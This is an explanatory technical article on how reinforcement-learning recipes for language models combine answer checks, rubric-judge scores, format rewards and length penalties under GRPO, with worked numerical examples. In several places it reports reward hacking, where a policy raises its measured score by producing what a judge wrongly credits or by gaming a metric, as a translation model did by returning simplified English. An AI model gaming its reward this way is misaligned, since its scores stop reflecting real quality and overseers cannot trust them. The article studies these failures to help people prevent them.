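# Combining rubric scores with correctness, format and length rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

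## Correctness checks, rubric judges and the group comparison that trains the model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a mechanical check, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running code against tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Many training recipes now add other rewards to it. For a rubric reward, a second language model (the judge) scores the response against a list of written criteria. A format reward raises the score of responses that have a required structure, such as tags around the reasoning, and a length penalty lowers the score of long responses.

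The optimiser takes one number per response, so a recipe must combine these components, most obviously with a weighted sum. The weights are an unreliable measure of how much the model will learn from each component, because the usual algorithm rescales rewards before using them, and a component whose scores vary more can outweigh one with a larger weight.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and a complete response sampled from it is called a rollout. Most of these recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

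1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the company's later reasoning models, used 16 for each of 32 prompts, or 512 rollouts a step.
3. The reward function scores every rollout.
4. A formula turns the scores within each group into advantages. A rollout's advantage measures how much better or worse it did than its group.
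5. The optimiser changes the policy so that the tokens (words or fragments of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less so.

The next step then samples from the updated policy. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

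If four of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. This calculation divides by eight inside the standard deviation, but some software divides by seven, which gives about ±0.94. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate.

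If only one of the eight is correct, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The success then gets roughly +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no learning signal. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that 18.34% of groups earned zero reward on every rollout.

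With this formula, only reward differences within a group affect the advantage. If all eight rollouts earn the same format bonus, the bonus raises the mean by the same amount and cancels out. Every token in a rollout also receives the same advantage, so a bad step in a rollout that scores well becomes more probable along with the rest of the rollout.

Clipping and a penalty restrain the update. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and the penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

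### What each reward reads and returns

The final-answer check compares the answer at the end of the response with a stored correct answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning before it. The comparison method depends on the task. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses literal string matching for one set of questions, Math-Verify, which tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, for another, and test cases for code. For a fourth set, it uses a small language model that reads the question, the known answer and the policy's answer and replies yes or no. Although this model acts as a judge, it is still a final-answer check because it never reads the reasoning.

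String matching can reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. *Beyond Scalars* (2026), which gives this example, uses a language model to review such mismatches. In a manual audit of 100 of the model's verdicts, over 95% matched those of human annotators.

The format check tests only structure, and typically returns a fixed reward if the structure is present. DeepSeek-R1 required the policy to put its reasoning between "think" tags. Such rules exist partly because a checker has to find the answer before it can compare it, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists format rewards among the usual remedies for brittle answer matching. DeepSeek added its accuracy and format rewards at equal weight. Others copied the pairing, and the table of open replications in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists "Accuracy, Format" as the reward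 for many projects.

The length penalty lowers the reward when a response has too many tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) tested its rubric-based recipe without the penalty, and average response length grew until training became unstable, with no matching gain in correctness. In the same experiments, plain GRPO's responses shrank to almost nothing. Responses can become far too long or far too short, depending on what the other rewards encourage.

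The rubric reward reads the whole response. Someone, often a strong language model, first writes a list of k criteria for the prompt and gives each a weight. The judge then decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. In the form that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, take over from the medical benchmark HealthBench, the reward is

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

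where w_j is the weight of criterion j and v_j is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Weights can be negative, for behaviour the response should avoid. The denominator counts only the positive weights, so a response that meets every good criterion and none of the bad ones scores exactly 1. Enough bad behaviour can push the sum below zero, and HealthBench clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, as the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) makes explicit.

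Judges differ in what they see and how they reply. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge answers a separate query for each criterion with a yes or no and a short justification. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) show the judge, but not the policy, the source document behind each question. Their judge can also give partial credit for a criterion.

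### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, is an early paper on rubric scoring for this kind of training. The team built about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science. OpenAI models, given the reference answer, wrote a rubric for every prompt. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote 16 rollouts per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The rubric score was the entire reward, with no separate answer check. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer check is a special case of their scheme, equivalent to a rubric with one criterion that a string match can decide.

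They turned the criteria into a score in two ways. One was a weighted sum like the one above, except that they phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation") and divided the sum by the total weight. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating did better than the weighted sum. Its relative gains over a judge that rated responses without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

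Much of that advantage seems to come from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts, the trained policy scored 23.9% when responses were rated without a rubric, 31.7% when they were rated against a reference answer, and 35.9% when they were rated against a rubric written from the reference. With a rubric written without the reference, it scored only 32.0%. The importance labels did not help. Deleting them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, which is too small a difference to show much but gives no support for careful weighting.

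A rubric judge differs from a learned reward model, though papers often use the two in the same role. A reward model learns from many comparisons between pairs of responses and then gives each new response a single score. Its standards are encoded in its parameters, where nobody can read or edit them. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 such pairs and used its own DeepSeek-V3 to supply the preferences that human raters traditionally provide. A rubric judge can be an ordinary language model with no special training, and its standards are written out in the rubric. The rubric score above has a maximum of 1, while a reward model's score need not have a natural maximum, so results about combining one of them with an answer check may not apply to the other.

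### One response, four scores

A response can reach the correct answer by an invalid method. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in both numbers, which leaves 1/4.

Suppose a policy writes that in two clear sentences inside the required tags. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for dividing top and bottom by a common factor, 3 for stating 1/4 and 2 for clear wording, and subtracts 4 for treating digits as factors. The positive weights add up to 10.

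| Component | What it reads | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | The final answer and the stored answer | 1 | 1/4 matches |
| Rubric reward | The whole response and the criteria | 0.1 | (3 + 2 − 4)/10 |
| Format check | Tags and answer position | 1 | The structure is present |
| Length penalty | The token count | 0 | Too short to incur a penalty |

A sound solution of the same length would differ only in the rubric row, where it would score 1. The answer check alone would give both solutions the same score. Under that check, if this rollout were one of the four correct ones in the earlier group of eight, it would receive an advantage of +1, and the digit-cancelling step would become more probable. Adding all four scores at equal weight gives this rollout 2.1 and the sound solution 3.0, which at least ranks them correctly. Other recipes give rubric credit only when the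 final answer is correct.

### What an answer check misses

Mang and colleagues had four annotators review correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on final-answer rewards, and they found six kinds of flawed reasoning. The most frequent, with 34 cases, was ignoring a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. There were also 22 numerical coincidences like the 16/64 one, and 21 "miracle steps", where a derivation goes wrong but the correct value then appears without justification.

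To find out where the miracle steps came from, they had the model answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other failure types. They suspect that the model had memorised answers during its original training, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) also found correct answers supported by invalid arguments in its case studies of olympiad problems.

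They then trained the same base model twice, once with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer and once with a rubric score instead. The largest change was in the share of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and acceptable reasoning. That share rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attributed to longer and more detailed derivations.

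I would not assume that the effect is this large in general. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks used to train the rubric scorer, and decided which reasoning was acceptable in the final evaluation. Human checks found its verdicts reliable, with no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but Mang and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a strong teacher. Because their scorer was trained on Gemini's marks, it is closer to a reward model that reads a rubric than to an off-the-shelf judge. The rubric score also replaced the answer check in this comparison, so the result shows that the check misses something but not how to combine the two.

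An answer check also fails to detect poor writing. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on accuracy and format rewards alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language and accepted slightly lower performance. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar problem in instruction following, where rule-based checks can pass outputs that are formally valid but still bad, and addresses it with a penalty based on a reward model's score.

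### What a judge gets wrong

An answer check is useful even when a judge reads the whole response, because judges make mistakes about correctness that a mechanical comparison would not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites an experiment on the MATH-500 problem set in which a language-model verifier produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers that it accepted) and 16.2% false negatives. In the 16/64 example, a judge that mistook the cancelling for a legitimate division would award all 10 points, raising the rubric score from 0.1 to 1.

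Splitting the judgement into criteria can reduce some of the judge's error. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly average out, so a rubric with five equally weighted criteria has a fifth of the error variance of a single criterion. They add that systematic errors do not average out and are the dangerous ones in training, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores highly. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek cited reward hacking as the reason for keeping learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training. *PaperGym* (2026) names two bottlenecks of Rubrics as Rewards, reward hacking and the cost of calling a judge several times per rollout.

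The damage a judge's errors do to the final model is harder to predict. Plesner and colleagues used a range of judges to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks that have no single answer to match. On HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 after training with the judge Grok 4.20 and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, even though GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the stronger models used as the reference. Very weak judges could still make a policy worse. After training with one of them, LFM2 24B, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored well below where it had started.

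## How published recipes add the rewards together

Published recipes combine rewards in three ways. They can apply several scores to the same response, as in the 16/64 example. They can use different rewards for different prompts, such as an answer check for an algebra problem and a judge for a photo caption. They can also split a single rubric, so that a program checks some criteria and a judge scores the rest. Researchers have published formulas for all three, and the digit-cancelling solution to 16/64 can earn anything from zero to full marks depending on the formula.

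### DeepSeek-R1's sum

For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the accuracy and format rewards. In the last round of reinforcement learning, the company mixed reasoning problems with general requests and wrote the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The reasoning term contains the rule-based accuracy and format rewards. The general term contains a preference score from a learned reward model, plus the format reward. The formula is written as a sum, but the rewards used also depend on the prompt, so a mathematics problem gets the rule-based rewards and a request for advice gets the reward model's score.

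DeepSeek's last training round ran for 1,700 steps. It used general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400, because DeepSeek found that longer training against the reward model could lead to reward hacking. The preference scores came from a learned reward model, so this result does not show how long a policy can safely train against a rubric judge.

### Several rewards on one response

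Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to answer questions about images. Their basic formula blends an answer reward with a rubric score:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{rub}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

A language model sets the answer reward by comparing the final answer with the reference and returning 1 or 0. The rubric score is the share of positive criterion weight that the response earns. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about seven criteria per question, which test whether the response describes the image accurately, draws conclusions that follow, and obeys the instructions. The judge sees the response and the criterion but not the image, so each criterion has to state the visual fact it tests.

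In V-Rubrics, a confirmed pitfall cancels both the answer reward and the rubric credit, whereas a negative criterion in the HealthBench formula subtracts points. The rubric writer gives each pitfall a weight of −1 or −2, but the weight has no effect on the total.

The 16/64 solution has the right answer, and it earns 5 of the 10 positive points for stating 1/4 and being clearly written. Without the veto, it would get 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but it gets 0 because it treats digits as factors. Under such a strict rule, a sound solution also loses all its credit if the judge mistakenly reports a pitfall. Tian and colleagues reduce wrongful vetoes by not counting a failed judge call as a violation.

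Training also uses a format reward of 0 or 1, which they leave out of the formula for clarity.

The model averaged 66.25 across four general and academic benchmarks after answer-only training, 67.74 after training on the blended reward, and 68.04 after training on a third version. The third version standardised the answer reward and each criterion's score separately, and it applied a criterion's credit only to the text up to the sentence the judge cited as evidence. Because both changes were made together, the extra 0.30 points cannot be attributed to either one alone.

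It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the rubric, because the two runs also used different batch sizes. The answer-only run drew 480 prompts per batch and updated the model on 96 at a time, while the rubric run used 192 for both. On a second set of seven benchmarks, covering visual mathematics, charts and logic, the rubric model led by only 0.51 points (62.45 to 61.94) and did worse than the answer-only model on two of the seven. Tian and colleagues suggest that rubrics help most on tasks where success depends on intermediate facts that the criteria score explicitly.

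Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, used a simpler sum for training on hospital decisions:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{rub}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{tag}}$$

Each reward term has a weight of 1. The format reward is for separating the reasoning from the answer, and the tag reward gives partial credit for well-formed tags when the full structure is missing. Correctness is scored only through the rubric. A language model writes the rubric with access to the patient's whole record, including what the doctors did next, while the policy sees only the events up to the decision. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, and the rubric score follows the HealthBench rule.

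If the format and tag rewards each have a maximum of 1, the digit-cancelling solution would get 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1 under this formula, and a sound solution would get 3. The format and tag rewards make up two thirds of that maximum, but they cancel out once every rollout in a group has the right tags.

The published results give little evidence about this choice of sum. The Qwen3-8B model scored 75.28% on the team's test before training and 77.95% after GRPO. Merging the trained model's parameters with those of the original then raised the score to 84.91%, so merging added more than twice as much as training with the reward did. The reward has no length term, and the final model's responses averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues attribute the longer responses to the rubric, which they say encouraged the model to list every clinical step.

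*RUBAS* (2026), a recipe for training AI agents to act safely, puts a condition in front of the rubric:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{rubric}} + R_{\text{reasoning}} & \text{if the rollout finishes} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it runs out of tokens} \end{cases}$$

The reasoning term is −0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning and 0 otherwise. It is meant to stop the policy from dropping its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. The judge scores only finished rollouts because it cannot reliably assess incomplete ones. With these constants, a finished rollout with no reasoning and a rubric score of 0 gets −0.6, slightly lower than the reward for not finishing.

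Few of these recipes come with evidence for their weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* does report runs with different rubric weights and a fixed length penalty. Every weight tried gave better results than plain GRPO, but performance fell once the weight passed a certain point. The paper's explanation is that a large rubric weight leaves the accuracy reward with too little influence, so the policy learns to satisfy the rubric at the expense of correct answers. In a second series of runs, which varied the length penalty, too large a penalty shortened the reasoning and weakened it.

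### Different rewards for different prompts

A model trained on many tasks needs more than one definition of a correct answer. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, trained vision-language models on 600,000 examples from 59 datasets, covering charts, science, spatial tasks, object recognition, counting and captioning. Every response gets the same three-part reward:

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{overlong}}$$

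The recipe changes the accuracy term from prompt to prompt, choosing from ten scoring functions. Multiple-choice, numerical and short text answers score 0 or 1. Answers that locate an object get a graded score based on how much the predicted boxes overlap the correct ones. For instructions such as "use fewer than 50 words", a program computes the proportion of constraints that the response satisfies.

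Qwen3-32B judges each response to an open-ended prompt on a scale from 1 to 10, using a reference answer if one exists. The recipe converts this single overall rating, which is not a rubric score, to a reward between 0 and 1. To reduce reward hacking, Sarch and colleagues instruct the judge to penalise responses that contain self-praise or comments on their own quality.

The format term requires tagged reasoning and a tagged answer, and some answer types also need exactly one boxed result. The overlong term is zero for most responses. It starts to fall 2,048 tokens before the length limit and reaches −1 at the limit:

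$$R_{\text{overlong}} = \min\left(-\frac{|y| - (L_{\max} - 2048)}{2048},\ 0\right)$$

Here |y| is the response's length in tokens and L_max is the limit. A correct, properly formatted response earns 1 if it is short, 0.5 if it stops halfway through that final stretch, and 0 if it runs to the limit. A short wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, which is more than a correct response earns if it runs to the limit.

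Under this formula, the solution that cancels the 6s in 16/64 gets full marks, just as a sound one would. The recipe includes a judge but scores numerical questions with a numerical check, so the judge doesn't read the working.

Routing by prompt also avoids having to weigh several scores against each other for one response. Vero compares rollouts only within a group, so a caption's rating of 7 out of 10 is never compared directly with the 1 given to a correct multiple-choice answer. The two rewards affect each other only because they update the same policy, and the balance between them depends partly on how many prompts of each type the recipe includes.

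Sarch and colleagues tested different ways of dividing prompts among task categories. Using equal numbers from each category raised the average benchmark score by 5.8 points over the starting model. Giving more prompts to the harder categories, or to those with larger images, raised it by 5.2, and favouring categories with longer reasoning raised it by 4.8. The average covers five categories but excludes the captioning and instruction-following category, which contains the open-ended prompts. The experiment therefore supports equal shares among mostly checkable tasks, but does not establish how many judged prompts to include.

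The complete recipe improved five already post-trained models by 2.9 to 5.4 points on 30 benchmarks. Those gains combine the effects of the data, the algorithm and the reward, so they cannot be credited to the 0.8 and 0.2 weights.

### Different checkers inside one rubric

A single prompt may call for both a mechanical check and a judgement. If a model is asked to simplify 16/64, for example, a program can verify the answer, 1/4, but not the method used to reach it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RLR³, which chooses the checker for each criterion, and tests it on visual questions.

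Each criterion has a description, a weight, a reference and a label of "essential" or "additional". If a program can check the criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and the program compares it with the stored target. The programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes and points. If no program can check the criterion, the language model scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1.

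The extractor never sees the target value, because it might copy the target when the response gives a different answer or none. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because a model that can work out the answer itself may credit the response with something it never stated. Yu and colleagues also bar the extractor from turning a complex criterion into a yes-or-no verdict for the program to check, since the program would then only be confirming the language model's opinion.

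The recipe rescales each criterion's scores within the group and adds them up using the criterion weights. It then multiplies the sum by two masks, each of which is either 0 or 1:

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k$$

Here s̃_k is the rescaled score for criterion k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. The content mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria get only partial credit. The format mask is 0 if the response falls into repetition or mixes languages. A response over the length limit also gets 0. The content mask prevents a response from making up for a failed essential criterion with points from other criteria, which a plain sum would allow. For example, if "divides top and bottom by a common factor" is essential, the digit-cancelling solution gets 0 no matter how well it does on the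 other criteria.

When a program can check every criterion, the method reduces to ordinary training with verifiable rewards. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with each on three open collections of visual questions. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks.

| Training collection | Answer-only reward | RLR³ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
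| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

An improvement in the average on all three collections is more persuasive than a single win, but some individual benchmark scores moved a lot in both directions. With DeepVision, the scores on two mathematics benchmarks, MathVerse and DynaMath, went from 73.9 to 79.6 and from 80.0 to 76.4 respectively. The team saved each model every 100 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of both methods. They selected the answer-only models the same way, and late overfitting was worse in those runs, so the selection does not obviously favour RLR³.

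A separate audit gives more direct evidence for using programs where possible. Yu and colleagues constructed 1,000 defective responses and measured how often the scorer wrongly gave them credit. Removing the programs raised this error rate from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses that never gave a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses written to fool the scorer. Letting the extractor see the target values was about as harmful, with error rates of 15.7% and 22.4%. Accuracy on ordinary responses was nearly the same with the programs (95.0%) as without them (95.3%). An evaluation on ordinary responses alone would therefore have missed the programs' benefit, which matters because training rewards a policy for finding unusual responses that the scorer wrongly credits.

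The audit tested the scorer, not a policy trained with it. The gains in the table reflect the whole method, including the rubrics, masks and rescaling, and it is unknown how much the choice of checker contributed.

### What large developers disclose

Large developers' accounts from 2026 are harder to turn into a formula. Microsoft AI (2026) describes balancing safety and helpfulness as a key technical challenge for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, because safety sometimes requires a refusal and helpfulness requires compliance. The company trained for both in its reinforcement learning runs. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* adds that the same reward treats unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects and combines them according to the severity of the potential harm. This explains the principle but not the relative penalties for a needless refusal and a harmful answer,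 which another developer would need to know.

Plesner and colleagues note that developers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness, citing the MAI-Thinking-1 report and Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6. They do not reproduce either company's formula. Sarch and colleagues complain that the strongest visual reasoning models come from proprietary training with undisclosed reward designs. Even Qwen3-VL, whose parameters are public, was released without its reinforcement learning code or data. As a result, most of the exact reward weights that have been published come from academic groups and smaller models, and they may not be typical of the largest training runs.

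| Recipe | Components | Weights | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, last stage | Accuracy, format, language consistency, preference score | 1 each | Sum; the prompt determines whether accuracy or preference applies |
| V-Rubrics, Tian and colleagues | Answer match, rubric, format | Answer 0.5, rubric 0.5; format outside the stated formula | Weighted sum; a confirmed pitfall cancels answer and rubric credit |
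| CLR-voyance, Nagar and colleagues | Rubric, format, tags | 1 each | Sum |
| *RUBAS* | Rubric, penalty for missing reasoning, completion check | Rubric 1; missing reasoning −0.6 | Sum if the rollout finishes; otherwise −0.5 |
| Vero, Sarch and colleagues | Accuracy, format, overlong penalty | Accuracy 0.8, format 0.2; penalty down to −1 | Weighted sum; the prompt determines the accuracy check |
| RLR³, Yu and colleagues | Rubric criteria, content mask, format mask | Set separately for each criterion | Weighted sum multiplied by both masks |
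| MAI-Thinking-1 safety reward, Microsoft AI | Unsafe compliance, unnecessary refusal | Described only as depending on severity of potential harm | Both count as defects in one reward |

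## Why a reward's weight does not set its influence

V-Rubrics gives its answer reward and its rubric score a weight of 0.5 each. The two have equal influence on training only if they vary by similar amounts within a group of rollouts, because GRPO's advantages depend only on differences between the rollouts' rewards.

### The formula for influence

Let r_ik be the score of rollout i on component k, and let w_k be that component's weight. The total reward for the rollout is the sum of w_k r_ik over all components. Putting that total into the GRPO formula gives

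$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(r_{ik} - \bar r_k)}{\sigma_R}$$

where r̄_k is the group's mean score on component k and σ_R is the standard deviation of the total reward. Every component has the same denominator. The numerator for component k has a typical size of w_k σ_k, where σ_k is the component's spread, meaning its standard deviation within the group. A component's direct influence is therefore its weight times its spread.

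Suppose a recipe adds a correctness reward of 0 or 1 to a judge's score from 0 to 10, with equal weights. Four of the eight answers in a group are correct, so the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge gives 8 to two of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones, and 4 to the rest, so its scores have a standard deviation of 2. The totals have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.06.

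| Answer | Judge score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 9 | +1.21 |
| Wrong | 8 | 8 | +0.73 |
| Correct | 4 | 5 | −0.73 |
| Wrong | 4 | 4 | −1.21 |

The judge's score moves each advantage by 0.97 and correctness moves it by 0.24, so the judge has about four times the influence. Because of this scale mismatch, training makes the wrong answers with high scores more probable and the correct answers with low scores less probable. In this group, a weight of 0.25 on the judge's score would give the two equal influence.

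The judge's scores in this example have no relation to correctness. Usually they have some, and then each component's influence also depends on the others. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure influence as the correlation between a component and the advantage. With the weights written out, their result is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{w_k\sigma_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\sigma_j\rho_{kj}}{\sigma_R}$$

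where ρ_kj is the correlation between components k and j. In the example, ρ is zero and the formula gives 0.24 for correctness and 0.97 for the judge. If the judge had given 8 to every correct answer and 4 to every wrong one, both values would be 1, even though deleting the correctness reward would leave every advantage unchanged. If the judge's scores had a correlation with correctness below −0.25, the value for correctness would be negative, and correct answers would on average get lower advantages than wrong ones.

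Correlations between components also change σ_R, especially when one of the components has a large spread. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), the same change in the correlation between two rewards affects the total's variance five times as much when one reward's spread is five times as large.

### Mismatch in real training runs

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a readability score. The reported values of both rewards lie between 0 and 1, but readability consistently varied more in the run for which they plot the spreads.

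GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models. With Llama-3.2-3B, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of this model's "translations" was a simplified English sentence with no Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the trained Llama's translations beat the original model's only 35.6% of the time. The other two trained models won more than half of theirs, so the mismatch did not always make the overall result worse. Neither reward came from a rubric judge, but the formula applies to any score.

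In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in a model that transcribes document pages. Their reward has 34 components for tables, charts, formatting and other features. In one run, the formatting term came to contribute the most to the ranking of rollouts within ten steps, while the table term's contribution fell by half and table scores got worse. They also found that regrouping components could change their effective weights. They sort components into panels and rescale the panel weights to add up to one, and when they moved the formula term into a separate panel, its effective weight fell to a quarter of what it had been.

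### When every answer is correct

The mismatch is most severe in a group with no wrong answers. Let correctness have a weight of 1 and the rubric score a weight of 0.1. All eight rollouts are correct, four with a rubric score of 0.7 and four with 0.8. The totals are 1.07 and 1.08, with a mean of 1.075 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1.08 - 1.075}{0.005} = +1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.07 - 1.075}{0.005} = -1$$

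Four correct and four wrong answers with identical rubric scores would also get +1 and −1. So a rubric difference of 0.1, which might come from the judge misreading one minor criterion, changes the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

A reward's weight does not set its influence because the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation. When only the rubric score varies, its weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so any positive weight gives the same advantages. Software usually adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.0001, which would only shrink the advantages to about ±0.98.

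In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, the same rubric differences would have a hundredth of the influence of correctness (0.1 × 0.05 against 1 × 0.5). The rubric's influence therefore goes from negligible to total once the policy answers a prompt correctly every time. As training produces more all-correct groups, the rubric's overall influence grows while its weight stays the same.

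A gate that gives the rubric reward only to correct answers does not help when every answer in the group is correct, because they all pass it. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) work through a group of eight correct answers, one of which scores 0.01 less than the others on a gated secondary reward. They standardise each reward separately before adding them, which gives that answer an advantage of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only −1.87, although it receives neither reward. Plain GRPO, with the same standard deviation formula, would also give −2.47 in the first group, but only −0.94 to each wrong answer in the second.

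Such groups are common enough to matter. Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with a gated length reward for every task. In the last 20 steps, 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates contained only correct answers. Removing all the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Some of the mathematics gain may have come from groups with both correct and incorrect answers, because the length reward also ranked the correct answers there.

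Conflicting rewards can produce the same amplification in a group with both correct and wrong answers. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, point out that negative covariance can shrink the denominator and turn noise into large advantages. Suppose correct answers earn 1 for correctness but are too long for a length bonus of 1, while wrong answers are short and earn only the bonus. These two rewards then sum to 1 for every answer, so tiny differences in a third reward determine all the advantages.

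### The claim about saturated format rewards

A format reward that every rollout in a group earns has no effect on the advantages, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. It still makes up much of the average reward on a training chart. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, nevertheless argue that a format reward can saturate early in training, meaning that almost every rollout earns it, and then dominate the total at the expense of accuracy.

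Zhu and colleagues tested a remedy for the supposed dominance by training a model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars from pictures, using format and accuracy rewards. Standardising the two rewards separately before adding them raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points. This result does not support their explanation. When every rollout in a group has the right format, both methods give exactly the same advantages, so any benefit must have originated in groups where the format still varied. The gains are also small enough that they could be due to chance differences between runs.

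Before saturation, a format reward can have more influence than correctness. If a fraction p of the rollouts earns a reward of 0 or 1, the spread of that reward is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is largest, at 0.5, when half of them earn it. Early in training, four rollouts in a group might have the right tags while only one has the right answer. The spreads would then be 0.5 and 0.33, giving format about 1.5 times the influence of correctness at equal weight.

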